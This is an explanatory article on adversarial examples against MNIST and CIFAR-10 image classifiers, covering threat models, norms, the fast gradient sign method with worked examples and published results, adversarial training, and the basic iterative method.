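# The fast gradient sign method and the one-pixel attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

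## What is an adversarial example, and why study it on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the one-pixel attack alter a picture so that an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, labels it wrongly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel, to any colour. People still name the subject of the altered picture correctly. Much of the research on both attacks uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

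An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong even though the input's true label has not changed. The change is called a perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that use adversarial examples as evasion attacks because they act on a trained model through its inputs. Poisoning attacks corrupt a model during training.

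### From pixels to scores, and back again

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It does this once per class, with different weights, and picks the class with the highest total. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a four-pixel picture of a cat with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, so the cat score is −96.8. The dog score is higher, at 437.9, so these are bad weights, and training consists of finding better ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers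 and ten possible classes, so even this simplest design has 30,720 weights.

A neural network stacks many such steps. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes every sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer again produces one score per class.

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In another of the Stanford examples, a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two other classes. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 3.2 − 5.1 = −1.9. A negative margin means a wrong answer, so an attacker who starts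 from a correctly classified picture must lower the margin from positive to negative.

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did on one picture. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. For the cat, it is −log(0.13) = 2.04. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over ten classes would have a loss of about 2.3.

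Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its average loss over many labelled pictures. It uses the gradient, a list of slopes that each give the rate at which the loss rises as one weight rises. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes how backpropagation computes these slopes by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. An attacker can use the same method to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value while holding the weights fixed. If the slope for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the slope is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss.

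In the simplest classifier, these slopes come from the weights. In the cat example, the slope for any pixel is very nearly 0.87 times the difference between the leading rival's weight and the cat's weight at that pixel, so brightening a pixel raises the loss wherever the rival has the larger weight. In a deep network, the slopes are exact only at the original picture and become less reliable further from it. FGSM relies entirely on the slopes to move every value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. The one-pixel attack searches by trial and error instead, using only the classifier's output probabilities.

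### Threat models

A claim that a classifier resists adversarial examples has a definite meaning only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The idea comes from computer security. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

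Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. The main division is between white-box attacks, such as FGSM, which use the model's weights and gradients, and black-box attacks, such as the one-pixel attack, which use only its outputs. Few outsiders can read the weights of a commercial system, but NIST studies white-box attacks anyway, mainly because they test a model against the worst case. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows that an image network's inputs are pixels, and can guess that an animal classifier was trained on pictures of animals.

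The goal can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Targeted results are hard to interpret without knowing how the target label was chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report them separately for a randomly chosen target, the easiest target and the hardest. The term "targeted" can be confusing in older papers, because Biggio and Roli use it for an attack on particular inputs, whatever wrong label results.

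That leaves capability, which for images nearly always means a limit on the size of the perturbation. This limit is fairly recent. Serban and colleagues note that early work on spam filters could let an attacker rewrite every character of a message, and they argue that small changes are no more dangerous than large ones to a machine that cannot tell them apart. The better reason for a limit is that it preserves the true label. A large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which makes "dog" the correct label. With a tight limit, researchers can test thousands of altered images without having a person check the label of each one.

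### Three ways to measure a small change

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. For a perturbation v with entries v₁, v₂, …, the ℓp norm is (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and research on adversarial examples mostly uses three members or limiting cases of this family:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it, written ε, lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares, take the root.
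- ℓ0 is the number of entries that changed at all. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so a colour pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue values all change. A limit on ℓ0 is a pixel budget, written k.

The table shows all three applied to both kinds of change, with values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assuming that no change would push a value outside that range.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 (pixels) |
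|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| MNIST, every value moves by 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 784 |
| MNIST, one pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two CIFAR-10 changes have nearly the same ℓ2 size, but the single-pixel change is 32 times as large in ℓ∞, and the faint overall change is 1,024 times as large in ℓ0. FGSM makes faint changes across the whole image, and the one-pixel attack can make a large change to a single pixel. The black-to-white pixel exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the FGSM image exceeds a budget of one pixel, so a defence that stops one attack is not guaranteed to stop the other.

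None of these norms matches human vision. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel value in a photograph of a cat, often by a lot, but the viewer still sees the same cat. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this mismatch and don't choose a best norm.

### The two datasets

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes a set of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, or 784 values. The digits come from two NIST collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' digits were much cleaner, so LeCun and colleagues took half of the training set and half of the test set from each collection. No writer appears in both the training and the test set. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels and centred it in the frame. The original images were pure black and white,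 and the scaling introduced the greys.

Unaltered MNIST digits are easy to classify. The error rates that LeCun and colleagues list range from 12% for a linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit easily after every pixel value has moved by 0.25. MNIST experiments therefore allow much larger values of ε than CIFAR-10 experiments.

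CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and the dataset leaves out pickup trucks to keep automobiles separate from trucks. Each image has 3,072 values, the first 1,024 for red, the next 1,024 for green and the last 1,024 for blue. According to the University of California, Irvine (UCI), which catalogues datasets, researchers at Toronto made CIFAR-10 in 2009 to evaluate generative models, and it was used to test classifiers only later. They took the pictures from Tiny Images, a much larger collection. UCI adds that Tiny Images has since been withdrawn because some of its web images contained sensitive material, but CIFAR-10 remains in use.

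Experiments on small images need less computation. An ordinary 800×600 colour photograph has 1,440,000 values, about 470 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and a study of attacks may need to train dozens of networks and attack each of them thousands of times. The problem is also unusually well defined. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list what made early research on adversarial examples tractable: a clear goal (a wrong label), fairly simple models, a simple limit on the perturbation, such as 8/255, and accuracy on a test set as the measure. They call robustness to such small perturbations a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved, and consider this robustness necessary but far from sufficient for security.

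Attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ from attacks on deployed systems. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimal perturbation. An attack on a camera must also work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting that are absent from MNIST's centred digits. Image size matters particularly for the one-pixel attack, because one pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image but a far smaller share of a 480,000-pixel photograph.

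### Where the idea came from

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. According to NIST, two teams independently arrived at using gradients to attack neural networks in 2013.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online copy 2017) considers classifiers that compute one number g(x) for an input x, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". This number is the two-class form of the margin. The attack starts from a malicious input and takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attack moves the input back into it. It repeats this process until g stops falling.

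The researchers first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, against a linear classifier trained on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. They limited the total change across all pixels to 5,000 grey levels, enough to switch about 20 pixels between black and white, and each step used 10 grey levels. The classifier soon mistook the altered 3 for a 7, although the image hardly resembled one. When the researchers added a term that rewards similarity to real examples of the other class, the attack progressed more slowly and produced a visible blend of the two digits.

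Their serious test was on malicious PDF files, which the attacker could alter only by adding keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to get nearly every file past a linear classifier. Neural networks looked much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues explained that g was almost flat over large regions, so the attack had no slope to follow and stopped. Adding the similarity term let the attack evade the networks far more often, so much of their apparent strength was due to the weakness of the search.

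Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and brought the subject to deep networks for images. Given an image x with m values, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced the demand for label l with a penalty. In the restatement by Carlini and Wagner, the attack minimises

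c·‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the model gives label l a high probability. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation, and an outer search looks for the value that yields the closest image with the wrong label. For each trial value of c, an optimiser named L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the slopes themselves are changing, takes many steps. All this work produces one adversarial example, for one image and one target. Goodfellow and colleagues called such examples expensive, and the cost was one reason for wanting a faster method.

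The attack worked on every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried, on MNIST and on two networks for larger photographs. They did not test CIFAR-10. Two of their MNIST networks made errors on only 1.64% and 1.54% of unaltered test digits. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, or an ℓ2 norm of roughly 1.7, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors in the same two networks. Even noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. Whether a small change causes an error depends on its direction, and random directions almost never do.

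Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, a photograph classifier, could amplify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but, as they noted, a large one does not prove that they exist.

They were less sure of the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which a test set would rarely contain but which are close to almost every image, much as rational numbers are close to every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues report that others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data.

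The 2013 results already did not fit this explanation well. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks trained on entirely different digits, which overfitting to one training set does not explain. Three of the classifiers in the MNIST experiments were also linear, with no hidden layers, so their decision boundaries had no folds that could form pockets. Their accuracy still fell to 0%, and the most accurate of the three required a change of only 0.062 per pixel, about the same as the deep networks.

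## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label, which took many gradient computations per image. Goodfellow and colleagues instead fixed the size and looked for the perturbation of that size that raises the loss most. If the loss is close to linear around the image, a short formula gives this perturbation from a single gradient.

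### Why the sign of the gradient?

Let J(x, y) be the loss on an image x with true label y, and let g be its gradient with respect to the image, so that gᵢ is the slope for the i-th input value. For a small perturbation η, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants the sum of products to be as large as possible and must keep every ηᵢ between −ε and ε. Under this ℓ∞ limit, using the full allowance at one pixel takes nothing away from any other, so the attacker can maximise each product on its own. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the product equals ε|gᵢ|, and the whole perturbation is

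η = ε · sign(g)

where the sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1. The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, written ε‖g‖₁.

Suppose an image has only three values, the loss has slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 with respect to them, and ε = 0.01. The sign step changes the values by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01 and raises the loss by 0.026. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.01, changes them by 0.01, −0.0025 and 0.0005 and raises the loss by only 0.021, because it changes the last two values by much less than ε allows.

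The best perturbation depends on how its size is limited. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the same linearised problem for any ℓp limit, with FGSM as the case p = ∞. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient. Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total of all changes, it changes only the single value with the steepest slope.

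The size of the change also doesn't depend on how steep the slopes are. When a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, its loss is very flat, but the signs of the slopes are still usable, so FGSM moves every value by the full ε. FGSM fails only where a slope is exactly zero. Lyu and colleagues set sign(0) to 0, so a value with zero slope does not move.

The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the network and on ε. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) focused on imperceptible perturbations and concluded from their experiments that the first-order term dominates in practice. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, however, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) warn that FGSM works only if the slopes at the original image predict the network's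 behaviour in the surrounding region, and that it is often a poor way to find the highest loss there. Multi-step attacks address this weakness by recomputing the slopes at each step.

### The algorithm

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the untargeted attack has five steps.

1. Choose ε.
2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss for the true label.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the slope of the loss for every input value.
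4. Replace each slope with its sign, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
5. Clip the image, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

As a formula:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), 0, 1)

The 2014 formula has no clipping step. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely shared implementation in which clipping is optional. Its printed formula for FGSM omits the sign function, evidently by mistake, since without it ε would no longer limit the change to each value. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives an exact clipping rule for values from 0 to 255 that keeps each value both within that range and within ε of the original. A single FGSM step cannot change a value by more than ε, so only the range limit matters for FGSM.

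The clipped step is still optimal for the linearised loss, because each pixel value moves as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. But clipping can weaken the attack considerably. For example, a black MNIST pixel with a negative slope cannot get any darker, so it does not change. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1 and half of the slopes pointed out of the valid range, clipping would cancel half of the changes.

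The targeted version replaces the true label with a chosen wrong label t and reverses the step:

x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), 0, 1)

The sign is negative because the attacker wants to reduce the loss for label t, which raises the probability of t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses either a random class or the class with the lowest predicted probability as the target. It also recommends using the network's predicted label instead of the true one in untargeted attacks. Otherwise, a network trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation.

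The attack needs only one call to backpropagation, but it doesn't check whether the label has changed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kurakin and colleagues measured an error rate of 63% to 69% on FGSM images for ε between 2/255 and 32/255. The same type of network made errors on about 22% of the unaltered photographs. Increasing ε sixteenfold therefore made little difference to the error rate, which suggests that the loss does not keep rising linearly with ε.

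FGSM also does not search for the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed for speed. If a change of 0.02 per value would fool the classifier and the attacker has set ε to 0.25, the attack still changes every value by 0.25 unless clipping reduces the change. A larger ε usually makes success more likely and the perturbation easier to see.

### How many small changes add up

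A linear classifier shows most clearly why such a crude step can do so much damage. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, w·x + b, so a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each entry of η has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every term of w·η is positive, and the score rises by ε‖w‖₁. With n inputs and weights of average absolute value m, this equals εmn.

Suppose a classifier for MNIST digits has 784 weights, each of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. With ε = 0.25, each pixel changes the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, and the score moves by 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8 in total. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the changes would cancel. The average movement would be zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35. The table adds the same calculation for a CIFAR-10 image, again with weights of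 size 0.05.

| Inputs | ε | Change in score, signs matched to the weights | Change in score, random signs (one standard deviation) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.25 | 9.8 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 8/255 | 4.8 | 0.09 | 55 |

The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. Lowering the score by 9.8 can take a two-class model's probability for the correct class from 99.3% (a score of 4.9) to 0.7% (a score of −4.9). With random signs, a shift that large would be 28 standard deviations from the mean, which helps explain why random noise causes errors far less often than an adversarial perturbation, even when the noise is much larger.

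Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture. A linear classifier's score depends only on how well the input lines up with the weights, so a faint pattern that lines up perfectly can outweigh a clearly visible digit that lines up only partly. They also argue that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel value differs by less than 1/255, because an 8-bit image file cannot record differences that small.

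Under their formula εmn, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the weights are smaller when there are more inputs. Designers usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, because a layer's outputs would otherwise grow with the number of its inputs. The shift then grows in proportion to √n.

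The correction matters most for large images. An 800×600 colour photograph has 1,440,000 values, so with weights of 0.05, changing each value by only 1/255 would move the score by 282. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/√n from 0.05 at 784 inputs, they are about 0.0012 for the photograph, and the score moves by 6.6. The same adjustment halves the CIFAR-10 figure in the table, from 4.8 to 2.4. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a wide class of untrained networks and found that it persisted after training, though strong regularisation (penalties that keep a network's response smooth) reduced it. Later research disagrees on whether this near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks.

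### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes that turns one score into a probability. Let y be 1 for a handwritten 3 and −1 for a 7, and let s = w·x + b. The model gives the digit 3 the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its loss is

softplus(−ys), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The product ys is positive when the model classifies the image correctly and negative when it does not. The loss depends on the image only through this product and always rises as the product falls, so the perturbation that raises the loss most is the one that lowers ys most.

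A permitted perturbation can lower ys by at most ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is zero, only η = −εy · sign(w) lowers it by that much. FGSM produces this same perturbation because the gradient of the loss is −y times w times a positive number. The argument involves no approximation, so it holds for any ε. Without clipping, the attack therefore adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the negative of that pattern to every 7.

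After the attack, ys has become ys − ε‖w‖₁, so the loss is

softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The 2014 paper prints softplus(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)) instead, with y outside the bracket. The two formulas agree for a 3, but for a 7 the printed one has the wrong sign in front of ε‖w‖₁. For example, a 7 with a score of −5 is correctly classified, with a loss of 0.007. If ε‖w‖₁ is 9.8, the correct formula gives a loss of 4.81 after the attack, while the printed formula gives about 0.0000004, which would mean the attack had reduced the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trace the error to a missing y in the sign of the gradient, which the 2014 paper gives as −sign(w) for both classes.

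The logistic regression model of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Since the attack is exact for this model, ys must have been smaller than ε‖w‖₁ for 99% of the unaltered digits.

A linear model can be less fragile than this. Galloway and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights that started as the average 3 minus the average 7, and with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the weights during training. The error under the same attack was 59%, but the error on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to 4%.

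Galloway and colleagues also disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that a person looking at the perturbation would not recognise any connection with 3s and 7s. They attribute the lack of resemblance to the sign function, which changes a pixel in the empty border, where the weight is almost zero, as much as a pixel in the middle of the digit. They tried another attack on their own model, using the gradient itself, greatly enlarged and then cut off at ±0.25. It caused an error rate of 58.9%, against 59.1% for FGSM, with a smaller average ℓ2 distortion (4.00% against 4.57%). The average 3 was clearly visible in altered 7s, and the average 7 in altered 3s. FGSM is the strongest attack on this model under an ℓ∞ limit, but part of its perturbation falls on pixels that have little effect on the classification.

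### Comparison with an L1 weight penalty

Training on the worst-case loss softplus(ε‖w‖₁ − ys) resembles a much older technique, the L1 weight penalty, which minimises

softplus(−ys) + λ‖w‖₁

where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both losses favour small weights. In the adversarial loss, however, ‖w‖₁ sits inside the softplus function, so the pressure on the weights depends on how well the model classifies each example.

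The pressure is the rate at which the loss rises with ‖w‖₁ if ys stays the same. For the L1 penalty, it is always λ. For the adversarial loss, it is ε times 1/(1 + e^(ys − ε‖w‖₁)). If ys exceeds ε‖w‖₁ by 5, the example is safe from the attack and the pressure is less than 1% of ε. If ys is less than ε‖w‖₁ by 5, the pressure is more than 99% of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this an advantage of adversarial training because its penalty can fade once the model is confident and correct, whereas an L1 penalty continues to shrink the weights. They acknowledged that this fading is not guaranteed and that adversarial training would worsen the fit of a model that already fits its data poorly.

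With more than two classes, the L1 penalty overestimates the danger even more. It treats the weights of each class as if the attacker could perturb the image separately for that class, but a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weights at once. The overestimate is larger still in a deep network. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an experiment on MNIST with maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with an error of more than 5% on the training set. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

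Galloway and colleagues found that the penalty did not fade when they trained logistic regression on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. For most of the training, ys was too small relative to ε‖w‖₁, so the loss stayed on the nearly straight part of the softplus curve, where adversarial training acts like an L1 penalty with λ = ε. Most of the weights shrank towards zero, and the classification came to depend on a few pixels. This model correctly classified about 96% of unaltered digits and 71% of FGSM images, up from 1% of FGSM images without the defence. But setting about 20 pixels to white at the positions of its most extreme weights destroyed its accuracy. The undefended model resisted this attack, so adversarial training had made the classifier more vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

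The maxout result is also weak evidence against weight penalties in general, because it comes from one brief trial on one kind of network. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) compares two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST with weight penalties of 0.0001 and 0.1. The stronger penalty made the network less vulnerable to adversarial examples, though the paper limits this conclusion to simple set-ups and does not present the penalty as a cure.

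### The 2014 attack results

Goodfellow and colleagues also applied FGSM to classifiers for all ten MNIST digits and to one for CIFAR-10. The table gives the error rate under attack and, where they reported it, the average confidence, which is the average probability that the classifier gave to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
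| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 versus 7 | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MP-DBM | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not reported |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network classified slightly more of the adversarial images correctly than the softmax classifier did, but its wrong answers had much higher confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore have caught few of its mistakes. Without an attack, a maxout network of this type misclassified about 1% of test digits.

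The MP-DBM is a generative model, so it learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to test whether this knowledge protects a classifier, and its error rate rose from 0.88% to 97.5%. They also averaged the outputs of twelve maxout networks, in case each had different weak spots, but an attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate.

Only the RBF (radial basis function) network behaved differently. It responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern, so its confidence fell from an average of 60.6% on unaltered digits to 1.2% on the altered digits it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks naturally immune, meaning that their confidence is low when the attack succeeds. The network still mislabeled more than half of the altered digits, and deeper versions were hard to train.

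An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, or about eight times the limit of 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. It would put heavy noise over a photograph, but it removes almost no information about an MNIST digit, because most MNIST pixels are close to either 0 or 1. After the attack, a black background pixel is at most 0.25 and a white ink pixel is at least 0.75, so rounding every value to the nearer of 0 and 1 would restore all the pixels that were purely black or white. The attacker would need an ε of 0.5 to turn ink and background the same grey. The FGSM tutorial for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, uses values up to 0.3 on MNIST.

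People may still find some of these images hard to read. The perturbations Galloway and colleagues computed against their L2-penalised model added a faint 3 to a 7, or a faint 7 to a 3, and the researchers judged the results ambiguous even to people. Legibility at the same ε therefore depends partly on the model under attack, because a perturbation that looks like noise leaves the digit readable more reliably than one that looks like another digit.

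For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues applied their ε of 0.1 to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, not to the original pixel values. They used the preprocessing code from *Maxout Networks* (2013), which applies global contrast normalisation and then ZCA whitening. As dp's software manual *Preprocess the Ground* describes it, global contrast normalisation subtracts an image's average from each of its values and divides the result by a measure of the image's overall contrast. ZCA whitening replaces each value with a weighted mixture of many values, with the weights chosen so that the new values are uncorrelated across the dataset and vary by similar amounts.

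A change of 0.1 on this scale does not equal 25.5 grey levels or any other fixed number. Preprocessing divides each photograph by a measure of its contrast, so the same preprocessed change corresponds to a smaller pixel change in a low-contrast photograph than in a high-contrast one. Whitening also shrinks smooth patterns, which vary a lot between photographs, relative to fine detail, so reversing it enlarges a smooth perturbation more than a finely speckled one. The attacker's limit is a box in the preprocessed values, but in the original pixels it becomes a slanted region whose size differs from image to image. The 87.15% error rate therefore cannot be compared with a later result at 8/255 of the pixel range.

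*Network In Network* (2013), which used the same preprocessing, lists an error rate of 11.68% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional maxout network trained without extra shifted or mirrored copies of the images. The attack changed each preprocessed value by about a fifth of a standard deviation and raised the error rate to more than seven times that figure.

The best-known FGSM image is a photograph of a panda, which is not from MNIST or CIFAR-10. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photograph correctly with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone a nematode, with 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this ε to match the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values to its own scale. *Adversarial Examples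 that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes the perturbation as too small to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file, in which case an attacker would have to feed the altered pixel values directly into the network.

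## Why is surviving FGSM not proof of robustness?

An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker pick any point in a box around the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box has up to 2³⁰⁷² corners, and FGSM tries one of them. Even if the classifier labels that image correctly, adversarial examples may still exist elsewhere in the box. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness, and a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. If a model classifies 60% of test images correctly under FGSM, at most 60% can withstand every allowed change, and a better attack may show that the share is far lower.

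### How one step can fail

Take an image with only two values, and let a and b be the changes to them, each between −1 and 1. Suppose that the loss, measured relative to the original image, is

L(a, b) = a + 0.1b − 2ab

At the starting point (0, 0), the slopes are 1 and 0.1. Both are positive, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 1 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.9. The step has lowered the loss, making the classifier more confident in the correct label than before the attack.

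The term −2ab causes the failure. The slope for b is 0.1 − 2a, which is negative once a exceeds 0.05, but FGSM moves b to 1 because the slope is positive at the starting point. A smaller ε hardly helps, because an FGSM step of any size ends on the diagonal a = b, where the loss never exceeds about 0.15.

An attacker who moves in steps of 0.25, recomputes the signs each time and clips the result to the box does much better.

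| Step | Slopes before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5, −0.4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1, −0.9 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.5, −1.4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.95 |
| 5 | 2, −1.9 | (1, −0.75) | 2.43 |
| 6 | 2.5, −1.9 | (1, −1) | 2.90 |

The first step moves b in the wrong direction, and the second corrects it. The final loss of 2.9 is the highest anywhere in the box. If the classifier makes a mistake whenever the loss rises by more than 2, it survives FGSM but fails against six small steps under the same limit.

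### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues applied this idea to images in the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image x and repeats a small sign step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size. The clipping must now enforce both the limit ε and the valid range, because several small steps can add up to more than ε. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by one grey level per step, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in grey levels. This rule of thumb gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough for a value to change by the full ε. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did for ε below 48. At much larger values, FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but its noise also made the photographs unrecognisable to people.

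The basic iterative method always starts at the original image, so it can stop at a lower peak of the loss instead of the highest one. The two-value example has a second, lower peak at (−1, 1), where the loss is 1.1. A search that starts at (−0.5, 0.75), where the slopes are −0.5 and 1.1, climbs to that corner and stops.

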